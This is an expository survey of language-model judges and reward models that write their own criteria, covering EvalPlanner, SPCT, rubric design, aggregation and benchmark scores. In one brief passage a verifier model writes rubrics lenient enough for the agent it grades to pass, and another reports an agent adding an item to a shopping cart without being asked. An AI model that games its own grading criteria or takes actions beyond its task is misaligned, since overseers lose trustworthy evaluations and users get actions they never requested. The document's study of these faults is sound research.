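# Judges That Write Their Own Evaluation Plans, Principles or Rubrics

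## Judges, reward models and where their criteria come from

In this field, a judge is a language model that compares or scores answers from other models or from itself. Developers use judges to find out which of two chatbots answers better. They also use them in training, where the scores determine which outputs the training algorithm makes more likely; a judge used this way is called a reward model. Any judge needs some standard of what a good answer is. For years people supplied that standard as a prompt, a list of rules or a large set of labelled examples. Since early 2025, researchers have been training judges to write their own standard for each question before giving a verdict. The standard may be an evaluation plan, a set of principles or a rubric (a list of separate checks), and the word "criteria" here covers all three.

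### Why models judge other models

Most chatbot requests have no reference answer, so older automatic metrics, which measure how closely an output resembles a reference text, are of little use. Nor can anyone write a program that checks whether a travel blog post is engaging. Human raters can judge this, but they are slow and expensive.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a strong model could stand in for human judges. It compared GPT-4's verdicts with about 3,000 votes from experts and another 3,000 from the public. GPT-4 agreed with the humans more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another.

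The same study also recorded where judges go wrong. When the researchers padded 23 answers by rewording and repeating list items, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 in 8.7%. Even GPT-4 made errors when judging mathematics. On ten questions, each judged twice with the answers in a different order, it accepted a wrong answer as correct 14 times out of 20. Instructing it to solve the problem before looking at the two answers cut the failures to 6, and including a reference answer in the prompt cut them to 3. These improvements came from changing the preparation and not the model, which is the basic reason to expect a benefit when a judge prepares its own criteria.

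### Kinds of reward model

Reward models became standard equipment through reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI set out the recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind InstructGPT. Contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt, a model learned from those rankings to give any answer a single number, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusted the chatbot so that its answers earned higher numbers. The usual way to turn rankings into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between their scores:

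$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a two-point lead gives about 88%.

A scalar reward model outputs a number and no text, so a reader cannot tell why one answer scored higher than another. A generative reward model writes out an assessment and states its score or preference in that text. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the training method SPCT, notes that a scalar model returns the same number each time it is run on the same answer, whereas a generative model can produce different assessments, which can then be combined. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that generative reward models typically beat scalar ones with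 the same base model in some reasoning settings, but take longer to run.

Judges also differ in what they output. A pairwise judge picks the better of two answers, and a pointwise judge gives each answer its own score. Pairwise judging handles small differences well, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten chatbots to 4,950 for a hundred. Pointwise scoring avoids this growth and suits training, where the algorithm often needs a value for a single answer. However, Zheng and colleagues warn that pointwise scores can miss subtle differences and may shift when the judge model changes. This distinction is independent of the previous one, so a generative reward model can be pairwise or pointwise. A pointwise judge may also read all the answers together before scoring each one.

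### Position bias and how researchers score judges

A judge comparing two answers may favour one because of its position. To measure this position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, producing pairs of very similar answers, and showed each pair to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer 75% of the time. Near-identical answers make this a hard test, and newer judges do better, but *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) still lists position bias among the known faults of judges, at 5–15%.

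The simple remedies are to randomise the order of the answers, or to run the judge in both orders and count a win only when the two verdicts match. Ordinary accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the gold label, which is the preference or correctness label that the test's makers treat as the truth. The second remedy leads to a stricter measure, position-consistent accuracy, which is the share of pairs that the judge gets right in both orders. A judge that always picks the first answer has an ordinary accuracy of 50% over both orders and a position-consistent accuracy of zero, while one that flips a coin each time scores 50% and 25%. Two papers that report "accuracy" may therefore be using different measures.

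Six benchmarks recur in work on judges:

- RewardBench, from Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, has 2,985 prompts in four categories (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning), each with one better and one worse answer, so that guessing scores 50%.
- *RM-Bench* (2024) tests for subtle errors and for the influence of style. As *AdaJudge* (2026) describes the design, each of about 1,330 prompts comes with three good and three bad answers in three styles, from concise to heavily formatted, which makes nine comparisons. In the hard ones the bad answer has the fancier style.
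- *JudgeBench* (2024) covers objective correctness in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), it has 350 difficult pairs, evaluates each in both orders, and left GPT-4o often only slightly above chance.
- PPE, from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), combines human preferences with questions that have checkable answers.
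- RMB uses prompts from real users and includes choices among more than two answers. Its gold labels are human or model preferences.
- RewardBench 2, from Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, has 1,865 prompts in six domains. For most of them the judge must find the one correct answer among four, so guessing scores 25%, and models score about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench.

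A high score on these tests does not guarantee a useful reward model. The PPE study found that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results when researchers used the models for training. Scores on RewardBench 2 correlate better with results in later use, but Malik and colleagues warn against choosing a model by its score alone, because a reward model works best when it shares a lineage with the model being trained.

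Scores from early 2025 do not describe the best judges of late 2026. In the comparison that Liu and colleagues published with SPCT in April 2025, the strongest public models included GPT-4o, at 86.7% on RewardBench, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 84.2%. Developers have replaced those models several times since. The older scores remain informative where one paper compares two methods on the same base model. RewardBench 2 is still in use, and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tests rubric-based judges on it.

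### Three ways to train a judge

The judges that write their own criteria rely on three general training methods. The simplest is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce chosen example outputs. For a judge, each example is a complete written judgment, from the criteria to the verdict. SFT teaches the format well, but it uses only good examples.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) also uses bad ones. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised it as a way to train on preferences without building a separate reward model first. For an input $x$ with a preferred output $y_w$ and a rejected output $y_l$, the loss is

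$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s_w - s_l)\big), \qquad s_i = \log \frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{p_0(y_i \mid x)}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an output, $p_0$ is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives to it, and β sets how strongly the method holds the model close to that copy. The loss falls as the preferred output gains probability relative to the rejected one, with the frozen copy as the baseline. Pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round have the largest effect. In a judge's case, $x$ is the question together with the two answers, while $y_w$ and $y_l$ are two whole judgments, one with the right verdict and one with the wrong verdict.

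Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a form of reinforcement learning. The model produces a group of outputs for the same input, each output receives a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm converts the rewards into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Outputs with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while a penalty keeps the model from drifting far from its starting point. Suppose a judge writes eight judgments of the same pair, earning 1 for each right verdict and −1 for each wrong one. If two are right, the mean is −0.5, each right judgment has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. A rare right judgment on a hard pair is therefore strongly reinforced. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and that pair provides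 no training signal. The group average serves as the estimate of expected reward, for which the earlier algorithm, PPO, needs a second large model.

### Criteria before judges wrote their own

The newer methods build on the work in this part, which dates mostly from 2022 to 2024. In the InstructGPT project, the criteria were instructions to human labelers. The labelers used a form to rate overall quality from 1 to 7 and answer eleven yes/no questions, such as whether the output contained made-up information or gave harmful advice. But the reward model was trained on rankings, so whatever the labelers valued ended up in its parameters, where nobody could read or edit it.

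*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) moved the criteria into plain text. The researchers, at Anthropic, wrote 16 principles for comparing two answers by harmfulness. One tells the model to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. For each comparison, the system drew one principle at random and asked a language model which answer fitted it better. More than 180,000 of the resulting labels helped train a preference model. Varying the principle made the preference model more robust than using the same one throughout. But the random draw did not take the question into account, and the researchers describe their choice of principles as fairly ad hoc.

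In 2023, Zheng and colleagues gave their judge a default prompt that listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria, whatever the question. For mathematics and reasoning, they had to write different prompts by hand, with correctness and helpfulness in place of that list.

Rubrics came from education, where a scoring guide sets out which aspects of an answer to assess and what strong or weak work looks like on each. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, defines a rubric as a set of descriptions with weights. If $c_j$ is the score on item $j$, between 0 and 1, and $w_j$ is its weight, the total is the weighted average $\sum w_j c_j / \sum w_j$. A rubric in this sense is the standard, and the judge is whoever applies it. Some systems let users write the criteria, such as Prometheus 2, which the survey by Liu and colleagues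 describes as a judge that accepts them for both scoring and comparison. The survey also describes TICK, in which a model already writes part of the criteria by breaking an instruction down into a checklist of yes/no questions.

The closest ancestor of the newer judges is a prompting method from Saha, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation*. It involves no training and has three steps:

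1. In the branch step, the model sees only the question and writes a list of criteria for it, each with a short description.
2. In the solve step, it scores both answers on one criterion at a time, for example from 1 to 5, in a separate call for each criterion.
3. In the merge step, it adds up the scores or makes a further call that weighs them and gives a verdict.

The program runs with the answers in both orders and declares a tie if the verdicts differ. The criteria adapted to the task, with almost none shared between coding questions and writing questions.

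On writing questions, with LLaMA-2-70B-chat as the judge, agreement with humans rose from 0.43 to 0.55, and the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the answers fell from about 52% to 17%. A comparison method that also wrote criteria first, but applied them all in a single call, stayed at 0.43. In this test, writing criteria improved agreement only when the judge applied them separately. A simple majority vote over several ordinary judgments reached 0.52, which is most of the full method's gain. With GPT-4 the improvement was smaller, from 0.59 to 0.62. The results cover one category of questions and models now long out of date, but they raise doubt about whether the improvement comes from the criteria themselves or from the extra computation.

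### Why hand-written criteria ran out

Different requests need different and sometimes opposite checks. Essays are judged on relevance, clarity and style, on which reasonable readers may differ. A judge has to check a proof line by line, because one false step can invalidate it however well it reads. When a request is harmful, the better answer may be a refusal, and the depth and detail that would improve an essay count against an answer that complies. However, the safety part of RewardBench includes 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words, and for these the judge should prefer the answer that helps.

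Saha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, argue that a fixed prompt reduces accuracy, and that rewriting the prompt by hand for every kind of task is neither scalable nor realistic. Training a model to imitate good human evaluators is also difficult, because there are almost no examples of how they proceed. Preference datasets record which answer won but omit the evaluator's reasoning.

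Researchers have plenty of gold labels, so they can let a model write many different criteria for the same question, apply them, and see which attempts reach the right verdict. EvalPlanner (Saha and colleagues) and SPCT both train on this signal, EvalPlanner mainly with DPO and SPCT with GRPO. The signal is easy to obtain and needs no human explanations, but it is weak evidence about any single set of criteria, because a judge with poor criteria will still be right about half the time when choosing between two answers.

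## What self-written criteria contain and how they become a verdict

A judge that writes its own criteria works in three steps: it writes the criteria, applies them to the answers, and combines the results into a verdict. EvalPlanner, which Saha and colleagues developed at Meta, labels these steps in its output, so they are easy to follow. In one example, the user supplies a sentence about a French pub called The Phoenix and asks for only two attributes, the name and the type of restaurant. The judge's plan is to check whether an answer gives both attributes, whether their values match the sentence, and whether the answer adds anything else. The plan also includes a reference answer, which gives the type as "French pub". When applying the plan, the judge finds that answer A adds a location and a price, that answer B gives only the two attributes, and that both write "pub" without "French",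 and it chooses B.

The reference answer is debatable, since "pub" is a valid type of restaurant. This didn't change the verdict, because both answers lost credit for it and the judge only had to choose between them. A pointwise judge with the same plan would have given a good answer too low a score.

Saha and colleagues write the process as a probability. For an instruction $x$, answers $a$ and $b$, a plan $z$, an execution $e$ and a verdict $y$:

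$$p(y \mid x,a,b) = \sum_{z}\sum_{e} p(z \mid x)\; p(e \mid z,x,a,b)\; p(y \mid e,z,x,a,b)$$

The probability of a verdict is a sum over every plan and execution that could lead to it. In a single run the judge produces one plan and one execution, so the verdict depends partly on which plan it happens to write. The first factor is conditioned only on $x$, so in this model the plan does not depend on the answers.

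### The forms that criteria take

Criteria come in several forms, which the table compares using one question. The corners of triangle ABC lie on a circle, AB is a diameter, and the angle at A is 14 degrees. How large is the angle at B? The free plan in the last row condenses one that EvalPlanner wrote, and the other rows are illustrations.

| Form | What a judge might write |
|---|---|
| List of criteria | Accuracy, completeness, clear reasoning |
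| Verification questions | How large is the angle at C? What do the three angles add up to? |
| Weighted principles | Correct final angle, 60%; valid geometry, 30%; clarity, 10% |
| Yes/no checklist | Does the answer give 76 degrees? Does it explain why the angle at C is a right angle? |
| Free plan | A worked solution that reaches 76 degrees, then criteria for checking the answers |

With a criterion such as "accuracy", the judge has to solve the problem while it reads the answers, when a confident wrong solution can mislead it. The worked solution and the first checklist question establish the expected result before the judge reads the answers. Zheng and colleagues found the same benefit when they added a reference answer to GPT-4's prompt. But if the judge's own arithmetic is wrong, every correct answer will fail the check. Weighted principles, the form that SPCT uses, also specify how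 much each consideration matters.

Saha and colleagues print three of EvalPlanner's plans in full, and the plans have little in common. The one for a triangle problem is mostly a solution. It uses the fact that an angle opposite a diameter is always 90 degrees, subtracts 90 and 14 from 180, and only then lists accuracy, completeness and relevance as criteria.

The plan for a programming task consists largely of unit tests. The task is to write a Python function that splits a string of nested parentheses into separate balanced groups. The plan checks the function's name, parameter and return type, tries the example from the task, and adds five more inputs with their expected outputs, including an empty string. It also expects an error for unbalanced inputs such as a single opening parenthesis. However, the task states that the groups are balanced, so a correct function does not need to raise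 an error but could lose credit under this plan for not doing so. The same language model carries out the plan in text, so it has to work out what the function would return by reading the code instead of running the tests.

The last plan is for judging responses to a request for a discriminatory joke about people with disabilities. It lists respect, empathy and compliance with ethical guidelines as criteria, sets a scale from 1 (highly discriminatory) to 5 (highly respectful), and includes a polite refusal as the reference answer. The scale rates one answer at a time, although EvalPlanner compares two answers. The plan also calls for sending recommendations to the assistant's developers, which cannot affect the verdict. An unconstrained plan can therefore include whatever suits the question, along with steps that don't help judge the answers.

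Saha and colleagues tested whether this freedom helps by comparing unrestricted plans with two restricted forms. They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on 2,500 mathematics instructions and evaluated it on RewardBench. The table also includes two scores from a companion experiment with the same starting model.

| Judge | RewardBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Starting model, no further training | 84.0 |
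| Trained to give a verdict with no written reasoning | 86.2 |
| Trained with a list of criteria | 83.9 |
| Trained with verification questions | 84.8 |
| Trained with an unconstrained plan | 86.8 |

The judge that wrote free plans scored 2.9 points higher than the judge that wrote lists of criteria. The list-writing judge did no better than the untrained model, and worse than the judge that wrote nothing before its verdict. Even the free-plan judge beat the one that wrote nothing by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. At this stage of training, writing criteria was no advantage in itself, and writing them in the wrong form lowered accuracy. Saha and colleagues attribute the free plans' advantage over lists to their greater detail. The results also fit a narrower explanation, that the planning prompt suggests including a step-by-step reference answer, which is particularly useful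 for mathematics and is missing from a bare list. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

### Whether the writer sees the answers

EvalPlanner's planning prompt contains the user's question but neither of the answers. Saha and colleagues left the answers out so that the plan would contain only the steps for evaluating them, with the evaluation itself coming later. A model that has already read the answers may lean towards one and write criteria that favour it.

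*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a verifier, a judge that decides whether an AI agent has completed a task in a web browser. In early versions, a single model call wrote the rubric and scored the agent against it. The model wrote criteria lenient enough for the agent to meet, or fitted them to what the agent had done. The researchers removed the problem by having a separate call write the rubric from the task alone.

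Writing the plan in a separate call, without the answers, protects it from their influence better than putting it under a separate heading in the same output. When Saha and colleagues test EvalPlanner, the trained judge receives the question and both answers in one prompt, then writes its plan, execution and verdict in a single response. It learned from plans that a model originally wrote without seeing the answers, but during testing the answers can influence the plans it writes.

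There is also a good argument for letting the writer of the criteria see the answers first. Criteria written from the question alone may be sensible but fail to separate two answers, because both meet them and differ in a way nobody foresaw. Rosset and colleagues tested an agent that was asked only to compare two shops' shipping options for a coolant sensor, but it put the sensor in a shopping cart. A rubric cannot list every unwanted action in advance, so the verifier makes an extra pass over the record of what the agent did and penalizes any side effects it finds. The rubric still comes from the task alone, and the later additions cover only side effects.

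In *Auto-Rubric* (2025), from researchers at Alibaba and Ant Group, a model call receives the question, both answers and the known preference, and proposes criteria that might explain that preference. A model then judges the pair with those criteria. If the verdict does not match the known preference, another call revises the criteria, and the loop repeats until the verdict matches or the attempts run out.

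Criteria that pass this test separate the two answers, but they may still be justifications made after the fact. A model that knows the longer answer won can propose "thoroughness" whatever the real reason was. The loop also needs a gold label, so it cannot run on a new question. *Auto-Rubric* avoids this problem by pooling the criteria from many pairs and selecting a small, varied set that a judge can use for any question. These criteria draw on real differences between answers, but they are not tailored to the question being judged.

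### Applying criteria together or one at a time

Applying the whole rubric in one call takes the least compute. The usual objection is the halo effect, in which a general impression of an answer, or its result on one criterion, affects how the judge scores the other criteria. The branch-solve-merge experiment was consistent with this objection, since criteria improved agreement with humans only when the judge applied them in separate calls.

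*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, with 50 instructions and five outputs for each. Experts had answered yes/no questions about every output, such as whether it met a particular requirement. The measure of agreement was Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank everything the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated. GPT-4o's agreement with the experts was 0.464 with one call per question, but fell to 0.167 with all the questions in one call. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's fell from 0.445 to 0.166. When the questions came together, the models tended strongly to answer "yes".

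In the same study, the differences were much smaller on student essays, where the criteria were graded qualities such as organisation and word choice. Separate calls were still usually better, but GPT-4o rated essay content more accurately when one call covered all the criteria.

Both of those models are now old. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three current ones (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) in both modes on 5,003 answer-criterion pairs from nine human-labelled datasets. It compared each model's accuracy with that of Jev, a specialised classifier. The models differed significantly from Jev in 8 of 27 comparisons when judging one criterion at a time, and in 7 of 27 when judging the whole rubric at once. This evidence is indirect, but it suggests that the choice of mode matters less for current judges than it did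 for GPT-4o. Separate calls raised the cost by about 80% for the OpenAI and Google models, even though the number of requests grew in proportion to the number of criteria.

### Verdicts in words and verdicts as probabilities

Each criterion needs a set of possible grades. More grades allow partial credit but leave more room for disagreement. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that write research reports, judges matched human graders with a macro-F1 of 0.72 to 0.76 on yes/no grading and 0.53 to 0.57 when there was a middle grade. Macro-F1 averages accuracy over the possible grades, so that a common grade does not dominate. Some of the drop is automatic, because it is harder to agree on three grades than on two. The result supports using yes/no items for consistency, but partial credit may still have carried information.

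A yes/no judge does not have to write its answer. A program can instead read the probabilities that the model gives to "Yes" and "No" as the next word. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, take the difference of their logarithms for criterion $j$ and convert it to a score between 0 and 1:

$$\Delta_j = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No}), \qquad p_j = \sigma(\Delta_j) = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

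If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. A written answer would be "Yes" whether the score was 0.75 or 0.99, but this method preserves the difference. It also avoids parsing errors, because the program doesn't have to parse any text from the model. However, the model can't reason about the criterion before it answers, and the developer needs access to its probabilities.

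Xie and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3 models of several sizes. On rubrics for general requests, probability scoring raised weighted accuracy from 0.518 to 0.766 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 0.888 to 0.907 for the 8-billion-parameter model. On science rubrics, macro-F1 barely changed for the smaller model (0.443 to 0.449) but rose from 0.609 to 0.756 for the larger one.

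A third method, training a simple linear classifier called a probe on the model's internal activations, did better than both. With it, the smaller model reached 0.835 on the science rubrics. The probe had the advantage of training on labelled examples, while the other two methods used the model as it was. But even after fine-tuning on the same kind of labels, the small model's written verdicts reached only 0.708. All the labels came from GPT-4o, so these figures measure how well a small judge imitates a larger one, which is not quite the same as judging well.

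Some developers now sell or release models that only return such probabilities. Rao and Callison-Burch call them decision models and tested two, Jev from TypeSafe and the Decider from Perplexity. The language-model judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as these models. Yet in both judging modes, each decision model was significantly less accurate than the language models in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. The user does lose the execution, the text that explains why an answer met or failed a criterion.

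### Combining the results

EvalPlanner produces a holistic verdict. After executing its evaluation plan, the model writes which answer is better without using a formula to combine the checks. If it weighs the checks against each other, it does so in the text. The alternative is for a program to compute the weighted average from the previous section.

The two can disagree. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a medicine leaflet, and the summary must be under 100 words and state the maximum daily dose. The rubric below follows the pattern Xie and colleagues use for general requests, with two hard criteria at weight 3 and four soft ones at weight 1.

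| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is under 100 words | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| States the correct maximum dose | 3 | No | Yes |
| Uses plain language | 1 | Yes | No |
| Mentions side effects | 1 | Yes | No |
| Has a logical order | 1 | Yes | No |
| Avoids repetition | 1 | Yes | No |
| Weighted score | | 7/10 | 6/10 |

A has the higher weighted sum. A sensible reader would pick B, because a summary with the wrong dose is dangerous however well it reads, and a holistic judge that noticed the error would probably agree. The sum lets four small successes make up for one serious failure. B would win only if the dose had a weight above 4, and the rubric's writer would have had to foresee that. But if a holistic judge prefers A for its polish, the verdict won't show how little the dose counted, whereas anyone can find the fault in the table and change the weight.

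A third rule avoids weights. Huynh and colleagues counted one essay as better than another only if it was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, a condition known as Pareto dominance. This cautious rule often gives no verdict, and it would give none here.

Human experts show this disagreement too. In the instruction-following data, the same experts answered the yes/no questions and gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5. Huynh and colleagues ranked the outputs by share of "yes" answers and by overall score, and the two human rankings agreed at a τ of only a little over 0.5. An unweighted checklist thus leaves out much of what experts consider. GPT-4o was also closer to the experts on overall scores (0.536) than on the separate questions (0.464), so breaking the task into parts did not bring the judge closer to human opinion. However, the two figures use different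 human scores, so the gap between them does not cleanly show which method is better.

A computed score has a practical advantage. Xie and colleagues point out that a judge can always derive a preference between two answers from their individual scores, but a preference doesn't show which criteria an answer failed.

### Faults found when building a verifier for computer-use agents

Rosset and colleagues spent weeks identifying how rubrics fail. Their verifier reads an agent's screenshots and actions and computes the same kind of weighted average, points earned divided by points available, but only over the criteria that apply.

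The rubrics repeatedly included what the researchers call phantom criteria, which are requirements the user never set. In one case, a user asked an agent to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and then find songs by the performers on Spotify. An early rubric gave points for ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent provided none of these, so it scored 5 out of 9 and the verifier recorded a failure. Without the three phantom criteria, the same work scored 5 out of 6 and counted as a success. The researchers now instruct the model to include only what the task requires. EvalPlanner's tests for unbalanced parentheses have the same fault.

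Dependent criteria cause a different problem, because they penalise one mistake several times. Another task was to list the members of two boy bands and report the net worth of the one with the longest surname. The agent chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, then looked up Timberlake's net worth. A naive rubric would penalise both the choice and the figure. The improved verifier judges each action by whether it was reasonable given what the agent knew at that step, so only the choice loses points. An agent can therefore earn a high score and still give the user a wrong answer, so the verifier also makes a separate yes/no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

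Other criteria apply only in some circumstances. In one task, a user asked for the price of a window seat on direct AirAsia flights between Singapore and Langkawi on certain dates, or confirmation that there were no such flights. The rubric gave 2 points for running the search, 7 for establishing whether direct flights existed and 4 for reporting the seat price. Flights did exist, and the agent earned 10 of the 13 points. If there had been none, an agent that searched properly and said so would have earned 9 out of 13 under a fixed rubric, because there was no price to report. The verifier therefore marks such criteria as conditional when it writes the rubric. If the screenshots show that the condition does not hold, it removes the criterion from both the points earned and the points possible, and the agent scores 9 out of 9.

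On 140 attempts, the finished system from Rosset and colleagues agreed with human verdicts at a Cohen's κ of 0.64, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Two existing verifiers, WebVoyager and WebJudge, reached 0.31 and 0.44. The new system accepted only 1% of failed attempts as successes, compared with 45% for WebVoyager and 22% for WebJudge, but it also rejected about a third of the real successes. The existing verifiers still performed worse when given the same underlying model, GPT-5.2.

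It is uncertain how much of this improvement comes from better rubrics, because the system also selects and examines screenshots differently. The researchers attribute roughly half of it to the rubrics, but they call this estimate anecdotal. They also tested whether it matters which model writes the rubric. GPT-4o's agreement with the human verdicts was 0.53 with its own rubric and 0.54 with one written by GPT-5.2. For o4-mini, the figures were 0.59 and 0.66. Agreement varied by as much as 0.07 between runs with identical prompts, so both differences could be noise. In this system, the instructions for writing a rubric seem to have mattered more than which model wrote it.

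## Learning evaluation plans from correct and incorrect judgments: EvalPlanner

Rosset and colleagues improved their rubrics by hand, rewriting the instructions whenever they found a new fault. EvalPlanner (January 2025) uses training instead. It starts from an ordinary chat model, the seed model, which writes several plans for judging the same two answers and carries out each plan several times. Training then makes judgments like those that reached the right verdict more likely, and judgments like those that reached the wrong one less likely. The method needs no human-written plans or human votes on the answers.

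### Answer pairs with a known winner

Saha and colleagues generated their training pairs artificially so that they would know in advance which answer should be judged better. For everyday requests from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, a language model answers both the original request and an altered version, and the answer to the altered version counts as worse. For problems from the MATH dataset, Mixtral 8x22B writes many solutions, and a solution with the correct final answer counts as better than one with a wrong answer.

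WildChat provided 17,588 pairs and MATH 4,141, or about 22,000 in total. The MATH labels are more reliable because a program can check the final answer, although a solution sometimes reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. The WildChat labels depend on the assumption that an answer to a different request is worse. That will usually be true, but it means all the worse answers have the same kind of flaw. A judge trained on them learns to detect when an answer doesn't address the request, but may learn less about choosing between two answers that do.

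### Forty judgments of each pair

A trace is one complete judgment, made up of a plan $z$, an execution $e$ and a verdict $y$. By the formula in the previous section, the probability of a verdict is a sum over all the traces that end in it. Nobody can compute that sum, since the number of possible plans is practically unlimited, so Saha and colleagues take samples:

1. The seed model reads the question alone and writes five plans.
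2. For each plan, it reads the question, both answers and the plan, and writes eight executions, four with the answers in one order and four in the other. Each execution ends in a verdict.
3. A program marks each of the 40 traces as right or wrong by comparing its verdict with the known winner.
4. Within each plan and each order, the program pairs every right trace with every wrong one.

If $r$ of the four executions in one order are right, the last step produces $r(4-r)$ pairs, which is three when $r$ is 1 or 3, four when $r$ is 2, and none when $r$ is 0 or 4. One question can therefore supply at most 5 × 2 × 4 = 40 pairs. Questions that the model always judges correctly or always judges incorrectly supply none.

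Using both orders is meant to make the judge's verdicts independent of position, but the pairing rule limits how well this works. Suppose the model, following a certain plan, always picks the first answer. All four of its executions are right in one order and wrong in the other. The program never pairs traces across orders, so this plan produces no pairs that DPO could use to correct the bias. DPO can correct a weaker bias, because that leaves some right and some wrong traces in each order.

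*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from an overlapping team at Meta, measured how often the verdicts of an 8-billion-parameter EvalPlanner changed with the order of the answers. The rate was 25.7% on the PPE questions with checkable answers, compared with 44.1% for its seed model, and 30.5% on JudgeBench, compared with 37.4%. Training reduced this small judge's position bias, but much of it remained.

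### Supervised fine-tuning and two rounds of DPO

Training has three stages:

| Stage | Answer pairs | Model that wrote the traces | What the judge learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5,000, half from each source | Seed model | One right trace per question |
| First DPO round | The same 5,000 | Seed model | Pairs of right and wrong traces |
| Second DPO round | About 17,000 new ones | The judge after the first DPO round | Pairs of right and wrong traces |

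SFT teaches the model to write the plan, the execution and the verdict in one response. Before this stage, the plan and the execution came from separate prompts. From SFT onward, Saha and colleagues use the default judging prompt from Zheng and colleagues, which has a fixed list of criteria and doesn't ask for a plan. The judge still writes a plan because it learned to in training.

As the previous section noted, that prompt contains both answers, whereas the seed model wrote its plans without them. In the second DPO round, the current judge writes five complete traces for each new pair, a program cuts out the plans, and the judge executes each plan several more times. So in this round, the judge also has both answers in its input when it writes the training plans. More than three quarters of the answer pairs belong to this round.

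The researchers did not test whether this affects the plans. They could have given the finished judge the same question with different pairs of answers and checked how much its plan changed.

### What a pair of traces teaches

Saha and colleagues present EvalPlanner as improving both the plans and their execution. Their formula for building the DPO pairs makes the claim about plans doubtful, because the preferred trace $(z, e_w, y_w)$ and the rejected trace $(z, e_l, y_l)$ in each pair contain the same plan $z$.

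The DPO loss depends on $s_w - s_l$, where each $s$ measures how much more likely a whole trace has become than it was under the frozen starting copy. The logarithm of a trace's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its parts, so $s$ also splits into a part for the plan, $\Delta(z)$, and a part for everything after it:

$$s_w - s_l = \big[\Delta(z) + \Delta(e_w, y_w \mid z)\big] - \big[\Delta(z) + \Delta(e_l, y_l \mid z)\big] = \Delta(e_w, y_w \mid z) - \Delta(e_l, y_l \mid z)$$

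The plan contributes equally to both scores, so it cancels in their difference. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of the plan by 2 and that of the right execution by 1, and lowered that of the wrong execution by 3. Then $s_w$ is 3, $s_l$ is −1 and the difference is 4. If the plan's log-probability had fallen by 10 instead, the scores would be −9 and −13, and the difference would still be 4. The loss is the same in both cases, so it does not directly push the model to write this plan more or less often.

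Suppose that, with the answers in a given order, plan A leads to the right verdict in all four executions and plan B in only one. Plan A is clearly more useful, but it produces no pairs, while plan B produces three, each with plan B on both sides. If the program also paired traces across plans, it could match plan A's four right traces with plan B's three wrong ones, giving 12 pairs that favour plan A and none that favour plan B.

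The text of the paper is not entirely consistent with its formula, in which the two traces in a pair share a plan. Saha and colleagues write that DPO contrasts correct and incorrect traces that "vary in both the plan and the execution", and the revised version of July 2025 keeps both the sentence and the formula. The two are compatible if the sentence refers to the dataset as a whole, which contains many different plans. The shared plan is the more likely reading, because the formula is more precise than the sentence and the paper elsewhere describes pairs "that differ in their executions".

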